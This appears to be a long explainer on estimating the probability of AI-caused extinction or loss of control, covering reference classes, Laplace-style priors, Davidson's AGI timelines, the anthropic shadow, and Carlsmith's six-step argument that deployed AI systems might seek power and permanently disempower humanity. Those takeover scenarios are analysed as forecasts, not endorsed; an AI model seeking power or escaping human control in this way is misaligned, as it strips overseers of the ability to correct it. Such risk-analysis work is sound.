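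The 2070 deadline can mislead because Freitas-Groff estimated the risk over the first fifty years after someone invents superhuman AI. That period ends in 2070 only if the invention happened at about the time he was writing. His arithmetic average for the first ten years is 1%. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2060 should start nearer to that figure, and should also allow for the chance that it doesn't arrive at all.

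The second digit of these numbers means little. Freitas-Groff calls the study rough, and some of its figures conflict. His summary gives 6.7% for extinctions caused by newly capable species, while his detailed section gives 8.2%. His 30.5% figure for AI's share of the economy is lower than every estimate he lists as an input.

### Apes, primates and the fate of the megafauna

Most of the extinction risk in Freitas-Groff's arithmetic average comes from the reference class of newly capable species, and the estimate for that class depends heavily on whether we compare superhuman AI's effect on humans to humans' effect on megafauna (large animals such as mammoths). About 50% of megafauna species went extinct soon after humans arrived, so 50% is the obvious prior if the comparison holds.

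But humans aren't the only animals that became cleverer than those around them. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans use tools and have large frontal lobes, and as far as anyone knows, none of them has driven another species to extinction. There are eight living species of great ape, counting humans. If AI is like a great ape picked at random, the expected share of species it wipes out is 50% divided by eight, or 6.25%. If it is like a random primate, of which there are about 450 species, the share is 0.11%.

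All three figures describe the same historical event. Their effect on a forecast carries through any later evidence, as with findings that are five times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't:

| AI is like | Prior | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 83% |
| A random great ape | 6.25% | 25% |
| A random primate | 0.11% | 0.55% |

The highest prior is 450 times the lowest, and the difference comes from the choice of which animals to count. This gap is wider than the 167-fold gap between the worried and sceptical groups in 2023.

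Dividing by eight also, in effect, assumes a one-in-eight chance that AI will resemble humans in whatever made humans so destructive, and a seven-in-eight chance that it will be as harmless as the other great apes. Nobody has evidence for one in eight, which comes only from the number of great ape species alive today. Someone who thinks the crucial ability is cumulative culture or long-range planning could look at whether AI systems have it and replace the one in eight with a better-informed number. If that number were 60%, the prior would be 30%.

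Freitas-Groff notes that other apes are harmless, which suggests that humans are a special case. But Freitas-Groff adds that humans are also the most intelligent case, and superhuman AI would by definition be more intelligent still, so humans may be the right case to look at.

The base rate also depends on which species are counted as victims. He uses a projection in which only about 16% of all mammal species die out within a century, whereas 50% of megafauna already have. Humans are large mammals, but there are 8 billion of them spread across every continent, and they can notice a threat and organise against it. So even if humans are a good stand-in for AI, mammoths may be a poor one for people.

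### Why control comes out more likely than extinction

For AI control over resources, the two overall averages are about 16% and 26%, far above those for extinction. Freitas-Groff says this surprised him. Part of the explanation is that extinction requires nearly everyone to die, whereas control comes in degrees, and large transfers of control have been common in history. People use about half of the world's land. Government spending in the United States equals 44% of its economy, and companies hold more than half of global assets. Several inventions have transformed society without ending it.

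Another part of the gap arises because Freitas-Groff uses different sets of classes to estimate extinction and control. The class he weights most heavily, newly capable species, gives almost the same estimate for both, at 6.7% for extinction and 6.0% for control. Known threats lower the average for extinction but have no counterpart in the control estimate. Governments and companies raise the average for control, and he doesn't use them to estimate extinction.

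"Control" is also a loose term here. One measure for governments is the share of people who are citizens of some country, which is 99.9%, but this does not mean that governments own 99.9% of what people have. The choice of measure can change the result for species too. Humans use 50% of the land, but humans and their domesticated animals make up only 0.016% of the living matter on Earth.

The result is an expected share, not a probability of losing control. An expected share of 16% could mean that AI is certain to run 16% of the economy, or that there is a 16% chance it will run all of it. The share also includes AI systems that people direct and can switch off. Freitas-Groff notes that AI could take over resources in a way that improves humanity's prospects.

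Even so, the comparison is a useful warning against treating a low extinction estimate as reassuring. Freitas-Groff thinks a future in which AI keeps people on Earth by force or manipulation could be about ten times as likely as extinction. He would put the probability of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, between his ranges for extinction and control.

### What people mean by "outside view"

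In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls someone telling him that people must use the outside view to understand an AI takeoff because nobody has seen one. He thought the lack of past takeoffs was instead a reason to trust the outside view less. If the world had been through dozens of takeoffs, their record would be an excellent guide to the next one.

Kokotajlo thinks the confusion arises because people use "outside view" for many unrelated methods. He has heard it applied to extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, averaging several models, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He roughly guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. Someone who says AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, or may just find the idea weird. If they just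 find it weird, the term makes their claim seem supported by studies of a method they didn't use.

He would reserve the term "reference class forecasting" for large samples of closely similar cases and call everything looser an analogy. By that standard, much of what Freitas-Groff collected consists of analogies. Freitas-Groff's species class covers hundreds of primates, but nearly all of its high figures come from one species.

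Several readers defended the term "outside view". One argued that outside-view methods use patterns across cases while inside-view methods use mechanisms, and that it helps to know which kind of argument is being made. Another thought people should just ask what a speaker means by the term. Kokotajlo agreed that this milder advice was sensible but still preferred to drop the term.

Forecasters can follow the milder advice by naming their cases and counting the outcomes. Some sceptics in the 2023 study began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, but they did not give a base rate. To get one, they would have to say which changes count and how many of them were slow.

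### Choosing a class to suit a conclusion

Even people who name their cases can pick the ones that suit them. David Manheim, a superforecaster, argues in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) that nobody can choose a reference class without already having some model of how the world works. His example is predicting how long Kim Jong Un will live. Kim was then 37, and life expectancy for North Korean men is 68. His brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A political scientist might prefer the record of dictators, or of dictators with nuclear weapons who know that Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programme and was later killed, a class that contains only Kim.

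Manheim suggests that the economist Robin Hanson would compare AI with other technologies that people expected to change everything but that had not yet attracted much investment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, might compare it with the evolution of intelligence, greatly speeded up. Rapid change looks unlikely under the first comparison and natural under the second. Each choice of reference class follows from what the forecaster already believes about AI, so the base rate adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

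Critics call the resulting exchange "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others even when no single one is right, and that the spread of their frequencies roughly indicates what is reasonable. Listing the classes also shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a given probability. In his study, only the megafauna class gives a probability of extinction of 50% or more. Someone who starts from that class has to explain why AI would be like humans and not like other apes, which people can debate using evidence from AI systems.

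This reply seems right but incomplete. Turning a dispute about numbers into one about how AI works is progress, but it doesn't settle the second dispute.

Manheim advises consulting several models. When readers asked how to weight them, and one offered $100 for a solution, he answered that weights are a poor substitute for understanding the process. For example, forecasters estimating the range of a future share price can treat the price as a random walk, in which each move is independent of the last. They then need to know only how much such prices tend to move, so the exact choice of shares for comparison matters less. AI forecasters don't have a model that has been tested as well.

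### Whether AI is too different from everything else

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole exercise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted in 2026. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class, and place events on a spectrum according to how closely past cases resemble them. Coin tosses are at one end. Car accidents come next, with estimates that might differ by 20% depending on the data, which is accurate enough for an insurer. Political events are further along. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone, which had no precedent, could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

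Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction caused by AI is far less like anything in the past than even those events. They believe a forecaster mainly needs to know whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it, and that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about either.

Freitas-Groff's results support much of this. A decision about great apes and other primates changes his estimate by a factor of 450, whereas car insurers can tolerate a 20% difference. Anyone who quoted one of his averages like an accident rate would claim far more knowledge than the exercise provides.

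Past cases can inform part of a forecast about transformative AI. Animal extinctions can't show whether anyone will build superhuman AI, but they are evidence on a later question, which is what tends to happen to less capable creatures when more capable ones take what they need without regard for them. A forecaster can use extinctions as a reference class for that question alone and look for other evidence on the rest.

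The objection also counts against optimists. If AI is too unusual for the fate of the mammoths to be relevant, it is probably too unusual for people's success with earlier technologies to be relevant either. Someone who fully accepted the objection could not use LeCun's record of countermeasures, or any other base rate, to argue that catastrophe is improbable.

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about governments using such estimates, because governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to people who may reasonably reject the assumptions behind the estimates. They don't object to academic forecasting, and they accept that it may help companies and other private decision makers. Someone who only wants a starting point for their own beliefs can accept a much weaker justification, if they are willing to revise those beliefs substantially.

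### Choosing classes in practice

One working rule these disputes suggest is to write down the classes, and the reason for each, before looking up any frequencies. Otherwise it's easy to keep the mammoths and drop the gorillas, or the reverse, depending on which gives the expected answer. This precaution can't work perfectly, since most people already know that mammoths are extinct. It also helps to define a class by a criterion and accept every case that meets it. "Mammals that arrived in an ecosystem with abilities new to it" includes humans, but also the mammals that people introduced to islands. In the data Freitas-Groff used, each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and introduced herbivores didn't raise it at all.

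The cases should also match the process by which AI might do harm. Car recalls are a poor match because regulators order more of them as they become stricter, so products could appear more dangerous even as society was getting safer. Megafauna extinctions are a better match, and dividing them by region makes the match closer. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of megafauna species died out. In Africa and Eurasia, where animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, only 11% to 26% did. The first group is a closer match for someone who expects AI to improve abruptly, and the second for someone who expects decades of gradual adjustment. People who disagree about the speed of AI progress can therefore use the same class, arrive at different priors, and trace the difference to that disagreement.

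Forecasters should then report the whole spread along with the number they settle on, because "about 4%" alone sounds like a measurement. Readers can see how much of the answer is judgement if the forecaster adds "0.005% from known threats, and between 0.11% and 50% from the megafauna, depending on which species I count."

Finally, leaving out one class at a time shows which class most affects the result. Freitas-Groff's exact weights are in a separate spreadsheet, but suppose that newly capable species get 50%, known threats 30%, past inventions 10%, and current AI systems and product defects 5% each. With these weights, his figures for extinction within fifty years average 3.9%, close to his own result. Leaving out known threats and scaling the remaining weights up to 100% raises the average to 5.5%, while doing the same for the species class lowers it to 1.0%. About three-quarters of that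 1.0% comes from past inventions, none of which has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior Freitas-Groff assumed before he counted them.

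## Setting a prior for an event that has never happened

Freitas-Groff's average of 3.9% for past inventions comes from a record of zero extinctions. Dividing zero by the number of inventions would give a risk of zero, which is too confident, just as three sunrises in a row don't make a fourth certain. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used sunrises to work out how much confidence an unbroken run justifies, and forecasters still build on his answer.

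### What a clean record supports

Suppose every trial, such as a day or a new invention, has the same chance p of producing the event, and nobody knows p. A forecaster can describe their uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values of p from 0 to 1 whose height is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The forecaster chooses a and b, and the average value of p is a / (a + b). If the event then happens s times in n trials, the probability of that record is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the two expressions and get

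p^(a + s − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − s − 1)

This is another Beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + n − s in place of b. Its average is the forecaster's new probability that the next trial produces the event:

(a + s) / (a + b + n)

So a and b work like imaginary observations. Someone who sets both to 1 reasons as if they had already seen one trial with the event and one without it.

Laplace set a and b to 1, which treats every value of p as equally likely. After n trials without the event, the probability that it happens on the next one is then 1 / (n + 2), a result known as the rule of succession. The Jeffreys prior sets a and b to 0.5, which gives 0.5 / (n + 1). It puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. Davidson (2021) explains in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that this extra weight reflects the idea that many events are almost certain to happen or almost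 certain not to.

| Safe inventions so far | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 80 | 1.2% | 0.62% |

Both numbers fall towards zero as safe inventions accumulate, but Laplace's stays at about twice Jeffreys'. A factor of two is small next to the disagreements among forecasters, so choosing between these two priors matters much less than choosing what to count.

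### Counting threatening inventions

Freitas-Groff searched a list of historic inventions for those about which he could construct a story of an extinction-like catastrophe. He then applied the Jeffreys prior in three ways. He first counted each invention separately, then counted fairly distinct categories of inventions. For the third count, he calculated the share of today's emerging technologies that come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used it to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed as threatening in their day.

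His formula for the probability of extinction is 1 / (2 + 2n), which is the Jeffreys result written another way. Solving it for n shows how many safe cases lie behind each of his fifty-year estimates:

| What counts as one case | Probability of extinction | Implied number of safe cases | Rates excluded at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threatening invention | 0.61% | 81 | Above 5.5% |
| A category of inventions | 5.0% | 9 | Above 40% |
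| A threatening invention, estimated from today's share | 6.33% | About 7 | Above 49% |

The last column doesn't depend on a prior. If each invention had a chance r of causing extinction, the probability that all n would prove safe is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 1% and solving for r gives 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which is 5.5% for 81 cases. The record is therefore strong evidence against rates above that, but only weak evidence against lower ones. If each of the 81 inventions had carried a 3% risk, the chance that all of them turned out safe would have been about 8%.

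Freitas-Groff expects his extinction figures for this class to be too high, partly because they start from 50% and leave out everything else people know, such as the hundreds of thousands of years humans have survived. He suggests treating them as something like an upper bound for a forecast based on reference classes. His final probabilities for AI are still higher than the priors in his study.

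### What counts as a trial

The same history of technology gives a prior of 0.61% if each invention counts as a separate trial and 5.0% if it doesn't. Counting inventions separately makes sense if people could not be sure the next one would be safe just because the last one was. If a new explosive was bound to be survivable because it worked much like the previous one, counting both exaggerates the evidence, just as counting several reports of one experiment as separate experiments would.

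The formula also assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of disaster. Suppose this chance is either 20% or 0.12%, the two medians from the 2023 study. Nine safe categories would then favour the lower figure by about 7 to 1, and 81 safe inventions would favour it by about 64 million to 1. These odds don't settle the disagreement, because the worried group's forecast was about AI alone, and its members can consistently believe that earlier inventions were nearly harmless. If AI differs from those inventions in a way that matters, such as being able to pursue goals of its own, their safety is weak evidence that AI is safe.

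Another judgment is how to divide up the possibilities before any trials take place. The principle of indifference holds that if we have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, we should give them equal probabilities. With two possibilities, extinction and survival, each gets 50%. Someone could just as well list ten possible outcomes of a new technology, of which extinction is one, and give each 10%. Extending Laplace's rule to k outcomes gives extinction a probability of 1 / (n + k) after n safe trials:

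| Safe trials so far | Two outcomes | Ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| 80 | 1.2% | 1.1% |

After 80 trials, it hardly matters how the forecaster divided up the outcomes. But someone who thinks superhuman AI belongs in a class of its own has no trials to draw on, so their estimate depends entirely on how they divide them.

The choice of time unit causes the same problem. Someone who knows nothing about the annual risk of extinction might treat every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which implies a 99% chance of extinction within a century. If they instead treated every value of the risk per century as equally likely, they would get 50%.

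### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson faced these problems when forecasting a different unprecedented event, the arrival of AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He published his report in March 2021, so its numbers are now a historical forecast. They cover when AGI would arrive, not whether it would be safe, but his correction to Laplace's rule works for any event with no precedent.

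He first applied the rule unchanged. If AI research started in 1956 and each year counts as one trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

However, a forecaster using the same rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. With two-year trials, the ten-year figure would have been 83%, and with one-month trials it would have been 99%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a forecast shouldn't depend on whether someone counts in months or years.

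Davidson's solution was to replace the 50% with a "first-trial probability" based on common sense and past cases. If that probability is 1/N, then in the simplest version of his method the chance of success on the next trial, after n failures, is

1 / (N + n)

In the earlier notation, this is a Beta distribution with a = 1 and b = N − 1. Laplace's rule sets N = 2. Davidson's central choice was N = 300. With that choice, 64 years of failure lowered the annual chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and the probability of AGI by 2036 was about 4%.

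The length of a trial then matters little. For example, a forecaster could decide that a project like this has a 10% chance of success in its first 20 years and choose N to match. Switching from years to months gives twelve times as many trials, but each starts with a correspondingly lower chance of success.

To choose N, Davidson used four reference classes. The first was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Adjusting for the missing failures, he guessed that such a field has a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century, which corresponds to N = 300. The second was notable mathematical conjectures, for which the data were better. About 1 in 170 unsolved conjectures is resolved each year, but he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. The third was developments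 that transform work and society, which are so rare that he argued for a first-trial probability below 1 in 130. The last was technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. Giving each of these a high first-trial probability would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs in a decade. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and favoured a first-trial probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

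His method also shows that a long run without an event matters less to someone who already thought the event unlikely. Suppose a traveller sees ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If they began by giving rain a 1 in 2 chance each day, they should now give it 1 in 12. If they began at 1 in 50, they should only move to 1 in 60. Someone who gives each threatening invention a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction would move to 1 in 1,081 after 81 safe ones, so their low estimate would come almost entirely from their starting assumption rather than from the safe record.

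Davidson's estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 also depended on the choice of trial. It was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' work, and 15% when he counted growth in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Research effort and computing power were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain more trials than the same number of earlier years. After weighting these versions and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

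Davidson's 20% by 2100 is well below the estimate of researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, who gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2042. Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI. He thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of 2021 fell so far short. It also meant that his method couldn't respond when they improved. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, his calendar-year version with N = 300 will give about 2.6% by 2036, down from 4%, however much AI systems have improved, because six more years will have passed without AGI and only ten will remain.

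One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of the method, rejected the method entirely, arguing that nobody can identify a clear-cut first trial, let alone give it a sensible probability that also applies to all later trials. Davidson accepted that real research isn't a series of identical trials, but thought his choice of inputs affected the results much more than that simplification did. That seems a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it implies that the result is mostly a judgment about how hard AGI is to build. A prior for extinction would likewise be mostly a judgment about how dangerous AI is.

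### Who has to prove what

Complete ignorance about AI would be no more a reason to expect safety than to expect disaster. But when people have no record to count, they often argue about the burden of proof. A sceptic might say that human extinction is an extraordinary claim, so we should assume AI is safe until someone shows otherwise. One version of this reasoning, which the blogger Scott Alexander calls the "safe uncertainty fallacy", is that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. To justify a low probability, a sceptic needs to point to something they do know, such as how hard it is to kill people in remote places.

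Defaulting to 50% whenever nothing is known is also a mistake. Superhuman AI could cause human extinction, end all disease without harming anyone, or never be built. Only one of these can happen, so they can't each have a probability of 50%. Someone who gives extinction 50% is giving it more than an equal share, and needs a reason for that too.

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* offers a more precise way to argue about the burden of proof. Karnofsky was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, the funder that published Davidson's report, and was arguing that there is a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important in history. He noticed that people often find such claims "too wild" before they can point to a flaw. He thinks they usually have a simple prior in mind, such as the tiny share of start-ups that become as big as Google. Once someone states that prior, others can ask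 how much evidence it would take to overcome it.

One obvious prior for Karnofsky's claim that this could be the most important century is very low. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, and a randomly chosen one has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important. Raising that to 15% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 2 million. Karnofsky replies that this isn't a randomly chosen century, because if humanity has such a long future, people alive today are among the very earliest. Suppose the most important event is the launch of a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation, and that it happens within the next thousand centuries. Each of those centuries then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it, and a likelihood ratio of about 180 is enough to reach 15%.

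That one step lowered the burden of proof by a factor of 10,000. A reader may well doubt it, since it assumes that a galaxy-wide civilisation is coming fairly soon on that scale, but they can see which assumption to dispute.

Karnofsky gives a similar answer to the objection that the world doesn't change that fast. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, which makes a sudden transformation look improbable. Over a longer history, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that trend has growth becoming explosive between 2043 and 2065. He warns against relying heavily on the projection. But someone who demands strong evidence because growth is normally steady has chosen the last two centuries as the relevant record, and should be able to defend that choice.

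The amount of evidence needed to support a given probability of extinction caused by AI also depends on what people count. Someone who starts from the 0.61% that Freitas-Groff got by counting single inventions needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 41 to reach 20%, while someone who starts from the 5.0% he got by counting categories needs a ratio of less than 5. Two people could therefore agree on how strong the evidence about AI is and still disagree about whether it justifies a 20% estimate.

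### Whether survival biases the record

Counting safe inventions may have a deeper problem. If one had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so people would find a clean record however dangerous inventions were. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that relying on observed frequencies leads people to systematically underestimate catastrophes that destroy observers. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could survive to see.

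Their main example can be illustrated with 1,000 inhabited planets. Each has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given period, and life survives an eruption only 10% of the time. About 500 planets have no eruption, and 50 have one and survive it. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, 50 have had an eruption, or about 9%. The true rate of 50% is 5.5 times as high.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should multiply their estimate by 5.5. If eruptions were as common and deadly as in the example, life would almost certainly not have survived many periods. Long survival is therefore evidence that eruptions are rare, and he argues that this evidence exactly cancels the bias.

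A worked case shows the cancellation. Suppose people on one planet look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, both survivable. They want to know whether the true rate is 1 in 11, as they observed, or 1 in 2:

- Life is about 78,800 times as likely to survive all 22 periods if the rate is 1 in 11.
- Among planets where life has survived, a record of exactly two eruptions is about 15.3 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 2.
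- Dividing the first number by the second gives about 5,150 to 1 in favour of 1 in 11.

Getting two heads in 22 coin tosses would give the same ratio in favour of a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance. People who worry about the anthropic shadow get the second step right but leave out the first.

Thomas compares this to a researcher studying the diets of people aged 100. If she chose them because they were 100, she can't learn anything about their diet from the fact that none of them had a fatal heart attack before then. But if she chose ten people when they were young and all of them reached 100, their survival is good evidence that their diet is healthy. He thinks the history of life on Earth is more like the second case, because nobody selected this planet for having survived.

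To test whether it matters that we couldn't have observed our own extinction, he imagines a Martian who faces no such risk and studies Earth's past from a distance. Unlike us, she could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. But she has the same geological record as we do, and he sees no reason why she should draw different conclusions from it.

Thomas makes a similar reply to Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who estimated the natural extinction rate in 2019 from the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed. Humans would be about a million times more likely to survive that long if the annual risk were 1 in 100 million than if it were 7 in 100,000. They worried that a species might need a very long time before its members could study their own past, so any species that could do so would find a long record of survival. Thomas answers that surviving for that long is itself evidence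 that the risk is low.

The most contested part of Thomas's argument is about what people can infer from being who they are. Suppose someone doesn't know which person they are, and thinks the world contains either 10 people or 100. They are ten times as likely to be any particular person in the smaller world, so learning which person they are seems to be evidence for the smaller world. If such reasoning is sound, any event that changes how many people ever live could need special treatment. Thomas would rather keep the ordinary rule of matching one's credence to the known chance, and not let everyday reasoning about coins depend on how many people exist. He expects others to disagree.

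Thomas's position seems right for the record of inventions. If safe inventions were no evidence about certain extinction, a forecaster who began with the Jeffreys prior would have to stay at 50% after 81 of them, and even after 81,000, which would be very strange. An AI catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would leave billions of people to record it, so the absence of comparable disasters from past inventions would be evidence about its probability even if Thomas were wrong about extinction.

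## Building a probability from the steps of an argument

A clean record of past inventions gives forecasters somewhere to start, but it leaves out what people know about how companies build AI systems and how those systems behave. One way to turn that knowledge into a number is to split the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply:

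P(catastrophe) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

Assuming that the earlier steps happened can change the result. Suppose rain is 30% likely on Saturday and 30% likely on Sunday, but wet weather tends to last, so rain on Sunday is 60% likely after a wet Saturday. The chance of two wet days is 18% (0.3 × 0.6), twice the 9% we'd get by multiplying 30% by itself.

### Carlsmith's six steps

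Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that people will build AI systems that seek power in unintended ways and permanently lose control to them by 2070. His estimate excludes catastrophes in which people misuse obedient AI.

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and can predict what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

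| Step, by 2070 | Estimate, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
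| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He gave the second step a 20% chance of failing, because narrow, specialised systems might do most of the work that seems to need planning. He was least sure how to think about the third step. Developers select systems for their behaviour and don't directly control the systems' goals, which makes hidden problems likely. But penalising visible power-seeking during training might remove most of it, and companies have good reasons not to release a system they don't trust.

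For the fourth step, he expected less careful developers to deploy risky systems and pressure everyone else to follow, though smaller accidents might prompt a response first. The fifth step is a big jump, since $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He gave it 40% because a world that had let things get that bad would already be coping poorly. The last step is partly a value judgement.

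In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The report still lists the original six numbers, so readers can't tell which steps he changed his mind about. Expecting AI sooner probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because raising the first step's probability to 100% would bring the product only to 7.9%.

### How much the total moves

Small changes to each step add up quickly. If we leave the last step at 95% and move the other five together, we get:

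| Change to each of the first five steps | Total |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points lower | 1.8% |
| None | 5.1% |
| 5 points higher | 8.0% |
| 10 points higher | 12% |

Few people could say confidently whether the probability of the third step should be 40% or 50%, but doubts of that size across five steps can change the total by a factor of nearly seven. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

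The steps are more useful for finding where two people disagree. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, assigned his own probabilities to a three-step version of the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He reached 77%, while Carlsmith's probabilities for the same steps multiply to 4.6%.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares' figure divided by Carlsmith's |
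|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Unsafe ones disempower humanity, catastrophically | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

The largest difference is over what happens after people deploy unsafe systems, while timing hardly matters. Part of that difference is a dispute about how governments react to accidents. Soares pointed out that governments hadn't managed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though it has few defenders and doubtful benefits. He expected them to do no better against an industry worth enormous sums. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but thought that an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international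 coordination. Soares agreed that it might, but he didn't expect such an attack, because the AI would have to be capable enough to kill millions but not everyone.

### Whether long chains understate the risk

Soares also thought the method had lowered Carlsmith's estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates it with a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump would have to get through six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's reasoning then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

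Silver may have been right at first to think Trump was unlikely to win the nomination. According to the entry, his mistake was to estimate the late stages as if Trump would still be the weak candidate of August 2015. If Trump won the first four stages, he would almost certainly be a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose three safeguards have to fail before a catastrophe, and people are equally likely to be careless or careful with AI. If they are careless, each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing. If they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Before we know which, each safeguard looks 50% likely to fail, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But the first failure is strong evidence of carelessness, so the chance of the second failing should rise to 82%, and the third to 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the correct answer of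 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

Caution has a similar effect. A forecaster who never goes above 80% on any step can't get a six-step total above about 26%, however strong the evidence. Soares observed that if people put roughly 50% on every step, six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected this habit of answering near 50%. Soares's own estimate also fell when he used more steps, from 77% with three to 69% with six.

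Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should use the method seems too strong. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman accepted that it's hard to imagine earlier steps having happened and to adjust fully for that. But businesses routinely predict how many people will complete a purchase by estimating how many will get through each stage, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the final figure. His example is weaker support for using the method in AI forecasts than it looks, because a business can measure each stage and correct its estimates.

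Carlsmith replies that some claims do require many things to be true. The claim that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should get a tiny probability, and anyone who refused to split it up could miss how much it requires. He thinks an AI catastrophe involves at least two or three separate claims, some of which have little to do with one another. For instance, how hard it is to make AI safe probably doesn't depend much on when AI arrives.

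### Other paths to disaster, and to safety

A chain of steps also leaves out every route to the outcome that skips one of them. Carlsmith acknowledged that this makes his figure a lower bound even for the danger he was considering. Someone might release a power-seeking system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, though Soares thought the addition should be larger.

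However, an account of how humanity survives can be just as incomplete. To show how much the framing matters, Soares wrote a chain of conditions for survival, in which people need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone trying to sound reasonable might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people don't strictly need all three. For example, they might manage with only 15 years, or a mediocre research culture might be good enough if the problem is easy.

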